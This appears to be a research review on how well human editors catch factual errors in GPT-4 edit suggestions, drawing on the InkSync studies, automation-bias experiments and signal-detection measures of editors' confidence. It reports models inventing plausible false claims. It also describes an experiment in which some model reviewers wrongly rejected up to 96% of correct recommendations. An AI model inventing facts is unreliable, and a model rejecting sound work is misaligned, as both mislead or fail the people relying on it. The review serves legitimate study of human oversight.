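# How well people catch factual errors in language-model edit suggestions, and how well they think they do

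## How people edit with language-model suggestions and how errors get through

Many people use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to edit existing text. A writer supplies a draft, the model proposes changes, called *edit suggestions*, and the writer decides which ones to keep. Many suggestions change only spelling or tone, but others add claims about the world. Models sometimes invent these claims, and the invented ones read as smoothly as the true sentences around them. A *factual error* is a statement that is false, or false for the reader it addresses. For example, a cycling tour may exist but be wrong for a customer who cannot ride.

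The person who accepts or dismisses suggestions is often the only check between the model and the reader. Tools differ a good deal in how much they show that person when they are deciding.

### From the chat window to the whole document

In an ordinary chat window, a writer pastes in a draft, asks for a change such as a more formal tone, and gets back a complete new version with no changes marked. The writer has to mentally compare the two versions to find the differences, then either copy the good changes over by hand or accept the whole new version. In *Beyond the Chat*, Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) asked 64 US office workers what they do with the model's version. Most (86%) said they work parts of it into their own draft, 39% sometimes ask the model for another round, and 17% copy the new version as it is; the answers overlap. About 60% said they check information from the model with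 an outside tool, such as a search engine, before using it. These figures are self-reported rather than observed.

A tracked change puts the suggestion inside the document instead. Laban and colleagues built an experimental editor, InkSync, that works this way and ran it on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. For each edit, GPT-4 returns the exact passage to replace and the new wording. InkSync underlines the passage, strikes out the old words, colours the new ones and offers two buttons, Accept and Dismiss. The designers instructed GPT-4 to favour small edits over rewritten paragraphs, so that users would judge only a few words at a time. But the chat panel also has an "Accept All" button. About a quarter of chat replies in the first InkSync study contained two or more edits, with a maximum of 14, and accepting them all with one click loses much of the benefit of tracked changes.

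Markers run in the background without a request, like a grammar checker, and underline passages that fit a standing instruction such as "fix typos" or "make this formal". Since the editor didn't ask for a particular change, they have no question to check the suggestion against. A typo marker is unlikely to introduce a factual claim, but InkSync also lets editors define their own markers. Laban and colleagues describe one that adds definitions of difficult terms for a school class, where every suggestion is a factual claim.

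*Delegated editing* leaves the most to the model. A person hands over a document with an instruction, the model changes it over many steps, and the person reviews the result afterwards. The reviewer sees all the changes at once, including those that build on earlier ones. Tracked changes help only if the reviewer reads them all.

### A closed zoo on its way into an email

Participants in the first InkSync study customized emails for a fictional travel agency. They had five minutes to turn a template of 100 to 250 words, full of typos and slang, into a professional message with recommendations for a particular customer and destination. Laban and colleagues found errors in the finished emails, including a recommendation to visit a zoo that had closed permanently in 2017.

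Suppose the customer is a parent with two children aged six to ten, one of the four customer types in the study. The editor types into the chat, "suggest something for the children". This open request asks the model for facts that the editor does not have. The editor could have kept the error out at this point by instead asking the model to polish a sentence about an attraction they know, which would leave it little to fill in.

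GPT-4 suggests a sentence about the zoo, which has closed. The sentence may well draw on pages written while it was open. InkSync shows the suggestion in colour at the end of a paragraph. It fits the request, suits the children, and is consistent with the rest of the email, so rereading it would not reveal the error. The editor needs to know the city or look the zoo up, and a search for its name would probably settle the matter in under a minute. The full version of InkSync also warns the editor that a suggestion contains new information, but the same warning would appear if the information were correct, as with a suggestion to visit an aquarium that is open.

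If the zoo is suggested together with two good edits, clicking "Accept All" accepts all three, and the editor may never have judged the zoo by itself. The underline and colours then vanish, and the sentence looks like any other in the email. A later suggestion may even improve its style. The editor can still catch the error on a last reading, if they read for truth as well as tone, or may happen to delete it while changing something else. A second person can catch it in an *audit*, a review of the finished text in which the software highlights all model-written passages for checking. If they both miss it, only the family can still catch it.

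A narrower request, an outside search, a separate decision on that one sentence, or a later review could have stopped the error about the zoo. Only a search, by the editor or a reviewer, establishes that the zoo is closed. The other steps limit how many claims enter the text or give someone a reason to check them.

### Added, distorted and missing facts

The mention of the zoo is an *added* claim. A tracked change makes it easy to see, but it is hard to judge because nothing in the document shows whether it is true.

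A *distorted* claim, by contrast, is usually easy to check but hard to notice. Suppose the template reads "children under six enter free" and the model shortens it to "children enter free", which is false for a seven-year-old. An editor who trusts the original can catch this by comparing the two wordings, without a web search. But the change looks stylistic, and nothing makes it stand out in a chat rewrite where half the words have moved.

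A dropped fact is hard to notice because nothing in the remaining text shows that it is missing. If the model shortens an email by cutting "book the boat trip two weeks ahead", every remaining sentence may be true, but the email may still lack something the customer needs to know. Tracked changes show the deleted words while the suggestion is open. Once it is accepted, only someone who remembers or checks the old version will notice the deletion. Even an audit can miss it. InkSync, for example, traces the characters that a suggestion inserted, and a pure deletion inserts none.

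Laban and colleagues instead sorted errors by what the claim got wrong. In 192 finished emails they counted 22 major errors and 53 minor ones. Thirteen of the major errors concerned the destination, such as an invitation to swim at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is forbidden. Six were suggestions that didn't suit the customer, such as cycling in Singapore for a retired person with limited mobility. The other three were overselling, which was also the most common kind of minor error. Across major and minor errors, 24 were suggestions that didn't suit the customer, and editors could have caught these without any search because the interface displayed the customer's description throughout the task.

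The count is a minimum because it excludes any error that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 listed possible errors, and the researchers confirmed about one in five of them. The researchers also judged only the recommendations that an email contained, so they would not have counted facts that it left out.

### Automation bias, vigilance and overreliance

Lack of time and knowledge explains some of this. Another cause is overreliance on automation, which psychologists studying cockpits and control rooms described well before language models existed. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley classed it as "misuse" and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on several years of experiments, used the term *automation bias* and distinguished two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they follow an automated aid's wrong advice without checking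 it or despite evidence against it, and an *omission error* when they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it.

In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Although the students knew that these instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, they followed the wrong instruction an average of 3.92 times out of six.

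The aid in the same experiment did help overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 events, and those without it to 84. An average score can therefore improve while people get much worse at the cases in which the aid fails. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. They knew in general that it made mistakes, but this did not get them to look at the gauge when the aid failed.

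*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports the same pattern in medicine. In its experiment, correct computer support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those working without an alert system.

The omission errors reflect a loss of *vigilance*, the sustained attention needed to notice something rare. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. This fits the travel email, where grammar, tone, the customer's wishes and a five-minute limit all compete with checking whether the zoo exists. An editor makes an omission error when a checker underlines a comma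 but not the false sentence next to it, and the editor assumes the sentence is fine.

*Overreliance* refers to a behavior, whatever its cause. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe it as accepting AI suggestions even when they are incorrect. They distinguish it from *adoption*, which is taking up a model's wording, structure or tone and may be sensible, as when a writer copies a true sentence. Their experiment, with 47 participants, measured adoption rather than overreliance, because they had checked the suggestions beforehand and left no wrong content in them. They also point out that most earlier research on overreliance used multiple-choice decisions with a right and a wrong answer, so open-ended writing is less well covered.

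An editor who accepts the suggestion about the closed zoo has overrelied on the model, but that alone does not establish automation bias. Skitka's students could see a correct gauge, whereas the editor may have had no contrary evidence without looking for it. People can also err in the opposite direction, by rejecting a correct suggestion, which is called a *false rejection* in editing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access left a lot of good advice unused. An editor who rejected every suggestion would catch every error but would also reject every correct suggestion.

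The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that the evidence for it in work with generative AI has grown. The report attributes the bias to people overlooking signs of error or thinking the machine's judgment is better than their own, and describes a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor. In its main example, a randomized experiment with 2,784 people on an annotation task, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effort result is directly relevant to editing, where accepting a suggestion takes one click and checking it means leaving the document. The report adds that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable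 people are for the result, and that researchers have little access to data on how people use these systems in practice.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness may be necessary, but it was not enough to prevent the bias in Skitka's students, who knew that their aid could be wrong.

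### The spell-checker experiment of 2005

The closest precedent in text editing is an experiment published in 2005 on a much simpler tool, the spelling and grammar checker in Microsoft Word. The information-systems researcher Dennis Galletta and colleagues had 65 students at a US university edit a business letter, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. They also divided the students at the median of their verbal scores on standardized admission tests, expecting bad advice to fool the weaker group but not the stronger one.

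The letter's fifteen test items were five real errors that Word flagged, five correct passages that it flagged wrongly, and five real errors that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out". The researchers counted how many errors of each type remained after a student finished.

With Word's checker on, students with high verbal scores and those with lower scores both left fewer of the errors that it flagged correctly, and the weaker students caught up with the stronger ones. On the false alarms, the two groups did about equally well with the checker off, and both did far worse with it on because they followed its advice and spoiled correct text, which is a commission error. The results for the errors that Word missed surprised the researchers. With the checker off, the students with high verbal scores were clearly better at finding these errors. With it on, they left about twice as many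 as with it off and did no better than the weaker group, apparently because they had stopped looking, not because they had lost the skill.

An earlier report in the San Mateo Daily Journal, from 2003, gives average error counts for 33 undergraduates in this research. Without the software, the stronger students averaged 5 errors and the weaker ones 12.3. With it, they averaged 16 and 17. Those last two averages exceed the fifteen test items of 2005, so the newspaper's figures must be based on a different count, and only the direction of the difference can be compared with the 2005 results.

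Word was wrong on ten of the fifteen items, far more often than the aid in Skitka's flights, and a letter with an ordinary mix of errors might well have come out better with the checker on. The results for each type of error do not depend on that mix, and those are the results that carry over to language models. The baseline carries over less well. Students with the checker off could find "role-out" using only their knowledge of English, but few editors know offhand which zoos have closed, so a study of factual errors has to measure separately what people would have caught on their own.

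## How to measure missed errors and editors' confidence

An editor whose finished text contains two false statements may have kept out eighteen others or none. To find out, a researcher has to know which suggestions were false, what the editor did with each of them, and which false statements remained in the finished text. The researcher also needs this information to check whether the editor's opinion of their own performance is accurate.

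### From the answer key to the final text

Before any editor sees a suggestion, someone has to decide whether it is true, including for the intended reader, and record the evidence. Judging afterwards is riskier because the judge may already know what the editor did, which could sway the decision on a borderline claim such as "an affordable city". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes work tests in which candidates use an AI assistant, with answer keys that trace every piece of evidence to a line of the test materials. For a travel email, the equivalent is a source and a date, because attractions such as zoos can close.

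Natural errors, which a model makes by itself, are the kind editors meet at work, but they may be rare, and the researcher can miss some of the same ones the editor missed. With seeded errors, which the researcher inserts on purpose, the researcher knows the total. In the second InkSync study, Laban and colleagues told GPT-4 to put subtle falsehoods into every other chat reply. This method no longer works with every model. In all five trials by Peh and colleagues, the model refused to state a falsehood, and it sometimes explained why, which revealed the trick. Their software now inserts the errors after the model has replied. They also recommend placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones, because otherwise a candidate can do well by rejecting anything odd.

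Studies that seed errors have an artificial error rate. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were always right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the radiologists saw simulated advice rather than a working product. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a study with a similar rate, in which 4 of 18 drafted replies to patients contained errors. An editor who sees a false claim every few minutes may well become more suspicious than one who sees one a week. Seeded studies are therefore better for comparing two interfaces than for predicting how many errors editors will miss in ordinary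 work.

The software should log every suggestion, what the editor decided, and when. Asking people later is a poor substitute. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that they would use AI on 33% of tasks but used it on 47%. Participants in *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) overestimated how well they remembered which of their ideas had come from AI.

The researcher has to check the final text as well as the log of clicks, because an editor may accept a false sentence and delete it a minute later, or dismiss it and then type the same claim by hand. The researcher asks what the editor caught only after the text is locked, since asking earlier would prompt the editor to recheck it.

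### Twenty suggestions, five of them false

Suppose an editor starts with an error-free draft and sees 20 suggested edits, of which 5 are false and 15 true. The editor rejects 2 of the false suggestions and 3 of the true ones, accepts the other 15, and makes no further changes. When asked at the end, the editor knows that 5 suggestions were false and believes they caught 4 of them. A second person then audits the text and marks one false statement as wrong.

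| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevented share | False suggestions kept out of the final text ÷ false suggestions shown | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| False rejection rate | True suggestions rejected ÷ true suggestions shown | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
| Errors left in the text | Number of false statements in the final text, whatever their source | 3 |
| False share of accepted edits | False suggestions accepted ÷ all suggestions accepted | 3 ÷ 15 = 20% |
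| Detected share | False statements the reviewer marks as wrong ÷ false statements in the reviewed text | 1 ÷ 3 = 33% |
| Overestimate | Believed prevented share − actual prevented share | 80% − 40% = 40 points |

The editor's five rejections reduced the share of false edits only slightly, from 25% of the suggestions to 20% of the accepted edits. The editor and reviewer together stopped three of the five errors, or 60%. The prevented and detected shares can't be added to get 73%, because they have different denominators. Laban and colleagues count an error as detected only if the reviewer labels it "Incorrect", so a reviewer who marks a false statement "Not Sure" or runs out of time has missed it.

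The number of errors left in a text matters most to its reader, but it is the easiest measure to misread. An editor who asks the model only to fix typos will leave almost no false claims, because the model introduces hardly any. In the first InkSync study, participants with only automatic markers had an average of 1.5 customized recommendations per email, while those with the chat panel had 5.5. Even if both groups checked equally well, the chat group would leave more errors. Dividing the number of errors left by the number of claims added removes this effect. Reporting the number of correct additions also helps, because an email with no recommendations has no false ones but is no use to the customer.

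Five false suggestions are also too few to measure one editor's rate precisely. If an editor stops two of five, the usual 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. Researchers therefore have to combine results from many editors, and the method they use can change the result. If one editor stops the only false suggestion they get and another stops one of nine, the average of their two rates is 56%, but together they stopped only 20% of the false suggestions.

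### Telling false from true, and being ready to reject

The prevented share overstates the skill of editors who reject many suggestions. Overall accuracy can be high even for someone who accepts everything, when most suggestions are correct. The editor in the example made 14 right decisions out of 20, but someone who clicked "Accept All" without reading would have made 15.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that these scores mix. In this model, every suggestion gives the editor some impression of wrongness. False suggestions give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the editor rejects whatever passes a personal threshold. A *hit* is the rejection of a false suggestion, and a *false alarm* is the rejection of a true one. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two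 averages in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The editor's hit rate is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, so d′ = z(40%) − z(20%) = −0.25 − (−0.84) = 0.59. An editor who rejected 40% of all suggestions at random would have the same prevented share but a d′ of 0.

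The threshold has its own measure, the *criterion*:

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here c is 0.55, and a positive value means reluctance to reject. (Studies that treat acceptance as the positive response reverse the sign.) Suppose a stern warning makes the editor reject four of the five false suggestions and nine of the fifteen true ones. The prevented share doubles to 80%, but d′ is still 0.59 and c falls to −0.55, which means the editor rejects more suggestions but is no better at telling false ones from true ones.

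Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a shift of this kind in *Beyond Accuracy*, although their reviewers were language models rather than people. Five models judged recommendations that came with increasingly detailed accounts of how another model had supposedly checked them. On average, the five caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most susceptible model went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to 96%, a change that a study counting only missed errors would not have detected.

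Where the threshold ought to be depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula, which in words is:

best threshold = (true suggestions ÷ false suggestions) × (stakes on a true suggestion ÷ stakes on a false one)

The stakes are the benefit of deciding correctly plus the harm of deciding wrongly. With 15 true and 5 false suggestions and equal stakes, the threshold is 3, so the editor should reject only when the impression is at least three times as likely to come from a false suggestion as from a true one. If the stakes on a false suggestion are ten times as high, the threshold drops to 0.3, and even mild doubt is enough reason to reject. The editor's actual threshold is about 1.4, which means the editor rejects too readily if the stakes are equal, and far too reluctantly if a false claim could spoil a family's trip.

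With so few errors, an editor may catch all or none of them, which makes z infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so the hit rate becomes 2.5 ÷ 6 and the editor's d′ becomes 0.57. Editors can also look things up, which the simple model leaves out. If they do, d′ measures the editor and the search engine together, so a study should also record who searched.

### Asking editors what they caught

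The simplest question to ask editors is how many false suggestions they caught. It needs a known total, as in the example, or a second question about how many remain in the text. Otherwise an answer of "four" could mean four out of five or four out of ten. Studies also differ in how they calculate the gap between predicted and actual scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) subtracts the predicted score from the actual one, so a positive number means that people underestimated themselves, while *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) subtracts the other way.

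An editor can give the right total by accident. If the editor had answered "two", the overestimate would be zero, even if they were thinking of two true suggestions they had wrongly rejected. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* deals with this by asking participants to judge each of their eight answers as right or wrong, and counting how many of these judgements are correct.

Asking editors to rate their confidence in each decision from 0 to 100% gives more detail. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, distinguish two qualities of such ratings. *Calibration* is good if, for example, about 75% of the decisions rated 75% certain are right. The editor in the example was right 70% of the time, so an average confidence of 90% would be 20 points too high. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is the ability to tell one's right decisions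 from one's wrong ones. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The editor's 14 right and 6 wrong decisions make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. If the right decision has the higher rating in 52 of those pairs and there are no ties, the AUC is 52/84, or about 0.62. Chance would give 0.5.

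People can be well calibrated without being able to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and the reverse. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who is 100% confident in every correct answer and 99% confident in every wrong one. That person is very overconfident but separates right from wrong perfectly. An editor like this could find every mistake by rechecking the 99% decisions. An editor who is well calibrated on average but has an AUC of 0.5 couldn't use their confidence to choose which decisions to recheck.

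In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) took both kinds of measurement from 246 people who solved 20 logic problems with ChatGPT. On average, participants thought they had solved 16.5 problems but had actually solved 13.0. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. The mean AUC was 0.62, so their confidence ratings only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

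The AUC can't be computed for someone who got everything right or everything wrong, which is a problem in short tasks. *Designing Against Deskilling*, which used a six-question test, had to exclude 64 of the 146 people in its control group from the analysis for this reason. Servajean and Servajean point out that the AUC also depends on d′, because someone who can barely tell false from true has little to base confidence on. They recommend dividing *meta-d′*, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings, by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. They estimated this ratio from at least 10,000 trials per model and task, and a five-minute email task will supply far fewer.

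Many studies ask instead whether people trust the tool or feel safe using it. This is weaker evidence of editors' confidence in their own checking, because someone can distrust a model and still be sure that they caught all its mistakes. Skitka's students underrated their flight aid but still followed its wrong instructions, which suggests that people's opinion of a machine may reveal little about their behavior. Participants in the study by Fernandes and colleagues estimated that they had solved 16.5 problems with ChatGPT's help and that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7. Both estimates could be shown to be too high only because each had a true value to compare it with, unlike a rating of 4 out of 5 for "I trust this system".

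Usability ratings can be higher among people whose writing contains more errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and Liao (2026) had 48 people write cover letters with an assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Participants whose instructions led them to think about how the system worked rated it as more usable than those who thought about what it did, but the first group's letters contained more grammatical errors.

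### How much of it is due to the model

As in the spell-checker experiment, separating the model's influence from what the editor would have missed anyway takes a judgement made without the model. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI advice. They counted automation bias only when wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement, which happened at a rate of about 7%. They also discuss the *weight of advice*:

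weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who moves from 20% to 30% after advice of 40% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The measure works only for numbers, is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. In editing, asking beforehand whether the zoo is open would reveal what is being tested, so a separate unaided group is probably the better comparison. Such a group is also useful for measuring confidence. In *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration*, people who decided without support had the closest match between confidence and accuracy.

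When people copy from a chat window, there may be no Accept click to log, so researchers sometimes compare the finished text with the model's output instead. Welzel and Vincent compared the texts' words, grammatical structure, meaning and sentiment. To measure word overlap, they divided the number of different words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. People writing about the same story will resemble the model anyway, so they also compared the suggestion with texts by writers who had no AI and had not seen it. Word overlap was 0.093 for these writers and 0.108 for those who saw the suggestion. Similarity of meaning was 0.64 without the suggestion and 0.68 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the high score is not evidence of heavy borrowing.

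These measures can show that a suggestion influenced a text, including in ways the writer didn't notice, but not whether the writer let an error through. Suppose the model wrongly suggests "The zoo is open on Mondays." An editor who corrects this to "The zoo is closed on Mondays" still scores as a heavy borrower, because the two sentences share five of their seven distinct words. An editor who rewords the whole sentence but keeps the false claim scores as independent, even though the error remains.

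## Manual editing, single tools and a combined interface compared

In their first InkSync study, Laban and colleagues compared editing by hand with four versions of partial help from GPT-4 and with one interface that combined all the help. They also counted factual errors in the finished emails, which few comparisons of editing interfaces do. The combined interface did well on language and tailoring the emails to the customer. The error counts are too small to rank the six versions, and efficiency was not measured as the time needed to reach a correct text.

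### How a model's reply becomes an edit

InkSync requires GPT-4 to return each suggested edit in a fixed format. The record contains the old wording, the new wording, the name of the tool that made the edit and two yes-or-no flags. One flag controls whether the software changes every occurrence of the old wording or only the first. The other marks edits that add new information, and the warnings in the second InkSync study rely on it. If the draft contains "Lets plan a trip too Paris", the record lists that sentence, the corrected version, the typo marker as the tool and "no" for new information.

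The software then searches the draft for the old words. If it doesn't find them, it discards the edit, so GPT-4 can't change a passage that it has misquoted. To add a sentence, GPT-4 has to quote existing text, such as the end of the previous sentence, and return it with the addition attached. The software compares the old and new text word by word and colours only the differences. If two suggestions cover the same words, the editor sees only the newer one. If the editor has rewritten the passage by hand, the suggestion no longer applies. These rules make it clear what will change and where, but they don't check whether the new words are true.

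Four tools produce edits in this format:

- **Chat** takes requests about the whole document. It replies in a side panel and places its edits in the text.
- **Comment** is a conversation about one spot. The editor selects a few words and asks for, say, more detail there.
- **Markers** run in the background and suggest edits of one kind each, such as typo corrections.
- **Brainstorm** offers three to five alternative wordings of a selected passage in a drop-down menu.

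Laban and colleagues analysed 60 Chat conversations, which averaged 8.6 messages between person and model, and 97 Comment conversations, which averaged 3.0. Comment replies contained exactly one suggestion 73% of the time, compared with 39% for Chat replies. Comment therefore comes closer to presenting the editor with a separate decision on each change.

GPT-4 was also slow by today's standards. On average, Chat, Comment and Brainstorm took six to eight seconds to respond and Markers took 16, a noticeable part of a five-minute task.

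### Six versions of the same task

Fifty-five people took part, but an OpenAI outage made three sessions unusable, leaving 52 for the analysis. Each person edited three emails, using a different version of the editor for each. The software randomly chose the versions and their order. Each task lasted five minutes and followed a one-minute introduction. The goals were to make the language professional and tailor the recommendations.

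The manual version was a plain text editor. The *plain chat* version added a chat panel whose replies appeared only in that panel, much like having ChatGPT open in another browser tab. A third version had only Markers, preset to look for typos and for unprofessional or informal phrases. The *localized* version had Comment and Brainstorm, and a fifth version had InkSync's Chat. The combined interface had all four tools.

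GPT-4 labelled the remaining language faults (typos, grammatical errors and informal phrases) and the tailored recommendations in each finished email, and the researchers reviewed its labels. The averages were as follows.

| Version | Language faults left | Tailored recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.9 | 2.9 |
| Plain chat | 12.8 | 4.3 |
| Markers only | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| Localized (Comment and Brainstorm) | 12.0 | 5.1 |
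| InkSync Chat only | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| Combined | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The two versions with markers left about half as many language faults in the emails as the other versions did (p < 0.01). Chat users could have typed "fix all the typos" and had the same model do the same job, but their emails still contained 11.6 faults on average. A tool that starts without a request seems to get work done that people forget to ask for or don't get round to in five minutes.

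Participants produced more than four recommendations per email with every version that included a conversational tool, about three when working by hand, and only half that with Markers. Those with Markers could have typed in their own recommendations, but perhaps they spent their five minutes accepting corrections.

The combined interface was close to the best single tool on both goals, and no single tool did that well on both. It did not clearly beat the best single tool on either. Its lead over Markers was 1.8 faults, with a standard error of about 1.1, so chance could explain it, and it had slightly fewer recommendations than Chat. One-click edits by themselves did little to improve the finished text. InkSync's Chat did slightly better than plain chat on both goals, but neither difference was significant.

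Participants ranked manual editing and plain chat lowest. They liked the combined interface and InkSync's Chat best, with no significant difference between the two. On a five-point scale, plain chat scored 3.2 for how easily people could integrate its suggestions, and the other versions with model help scored between 4.0 and 4.3.

### What the study meant by efficiency

The phrase "more efficient editing" in the summary of the InkSync paper refers to how quickly people's emails moved away from the original template. Every few seconds, the software measured this distance as the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the template into the current email. Everyone had the same five minutes, so the study has no finishing times to compare.

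By this measure, the combined interface was fastest, manual editing was second slowest, and plain chat was slowest. All the versions with one-click edits were faster than manual editing (p < 0.01).

The measure gives larger changes higher scores, whether or not they are accurate. Correcting "too" to "to" moves the text one character away from the template, while accepting a 120-character sentence about a zoo that has closed moves it 120. An editor who discovers the closure and deletes the sentence moves the text back towards the template, and so appears less efficient than one who never checked. Similarly, a spell-checker that fixed every fault in the template would score far lower than a chatbot that added three paragraphs about attractions that don't exist.

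Plain chat may also have had an unfair handicap. To stop participants from importing outside text, the software blocked them from pasting more than 50 characters at once, which is less than a typical sentence. Laban and colleagues mention no exception for plain chat. If the block applied there too, participants had to retype the model's suggestions or copy them in fragments, which people using ChatGPT at work don't have to do. Some of the gap between plain chat and InkSync's Chat would then come from the paste limit rather than from one-click edits.

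### Too few errors to rank the interfaces

None of the six versions warned editors about new claims or helped check them. The error counts therefore show how many errors people left in or wrote themselves when they had only their own knowledge and whatever they chose to look up.

| Version | Emails | Major errors | Minor errors | Major errors per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 34 | 3 (9%) | 9 | 3.0 |
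| Plain chat | 29 | 5 (17%) | 6 | 4.0 |
| Markers only | 32 | 1 (3%) | 7 | 2.1 |
| Localized | 32 | 5 (16%) | 8 | 3.1 |
| InkSync Chat only | 30 | 5 (17%) | 15 | 3.0 |
| Combined | 35 | 3 (9%) | 8 | 1.7 |

The percentages are major errors divided by emails. Laban and colleagues read them as the share of emails with a major error, which is right only if no email had more than one. The email counts also don't match the number of participants. Fifty-two people with three emails each should produce 156, but the six versions add up to 192, enough for 64 people. An appendix gives one test result for 65 participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The last column is calculated from the paper's averages by dividing the errors in each version by the approximate number of recommendations.

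Laban and colleagues conclude that conversational tools make a major error more likely, with 14.8% of emails affected against 6% for manual editing and Markers. Their counts are 18 out of 126, or 14.3%, and 4 out of 66. If every email were independent, a standard test would give a p-value of about 0.09, so a gap at least this large would occur about 9% of the time even if the tools made no difference. The result is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold.

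The evidence is probably weaker than a p-value of 0.09 suggests, because the emails weren't independent. Each participant edited several, so a careless participant could contribute several errors. People using the chat tools also tended to get the same ideas. Laban and colleagues counted how many emails each recommendation appeared in, and the versions without a conversational tool had the highest proportion of recommendations that appeared in only one. If GPT-4 recommends the same closed zoo to three participants, that counts as three errors, although the model made one mistake.

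Single versions are even harder to tell apart. With 3 errors in 34 emails, the true rate for manual editing could plausibly be from 3% to 23%, and with 5 in 30, the rate for InkSync's Chat could be from 7% to 34%. If the true rates matched the observed ones, a study would need roughly 280 emails per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this one had about 32.

The conversational versions together had about 2.9 major errors per 100 recommendations, close to the rate of about 2.7 for the other two. On these figures, chat led to more errors because it led to more claims, and a claim in a chat-assisted email was about as likely to be false as one in an email edited by hand. Customers still receive the extra errors along with the extra recommendations. The combined interface had the lowest rate, at 1.7, but two more errors would have raised it to 2.9, close to the rate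 for manual editing.

All six major errors involving a suggestion unsuitable for the customer came from the three versions with a general chat panel. The localized version had none of these, but it had five major errors about the destination, more than any other version. Its editors asked about one spot in the text at a time and usually got one suggestion back, but this didn't visibly protect them from false facts. Both patterns are worth testing in a larger study.

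The three major errors in the manual version were also about the destination, and no model had suggested them. People make factual errors without a model's help, so some of the errors in the other versions may also be their own. Researchers know little about how often this happens. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) points out that since language models became common, work on factual errors has concentrated on the text they generate, and few studies deal with the errors people make.

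The way the researchers found errors could also favour the versions with model help, because GPT-4 both wrote the suggestions and listed the possible errors. Laban and colleagues expect it to have missed about as many errors in every version. But if GPT-4 recommended a zoo because it took the zoo to be open, it would probably make the same mistake when it checked the email. It would not have that reason to miss a participant's own mistake, so the counts may fall further short of the true number of errors in the versions with chat.

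In this study, Laban and colleagues counted the errors in the finished emails but not the false suggestions that participants saw and dismissed, so the share of false suggestions that editors kept out is unknown for all six versions. They measured that share only in the second study, which compared chat with and without checking aids. The InkSync results therefore don't show whether editors catch a larger share of false suggestions with a combined interface than with a single tool.

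### Speed when the right answer is known

In *DirectGPT*, Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2024) measured how long people took to finish a task. Their interface lets people point at what they want to change. For example, a user can select two words in a story, type "synonym", and see only those words change. The software sends GPT-3.5 the surrounding text with a blank in place of the selection, asks only for the missing part, and inserts the answer itself, so the model can't alter the rest of the text. The interface also has an undo button and turns earlier requests into reusable buttons.

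Twelve participants edited stories, computer code and simple drawings with DirectGPT and with a replica of ChatGPT. They averaged 56 seconds per task with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the replica. About a quarter of the difference was time spent waiting for the model. The gap was largest for text, at 1 minute 18 seconds. These averages probably understate DirectGPT's advantage, because each task had a three-minute limit, which participants hit in 35% of tasks with the replica but only 8% with DirectGPT.

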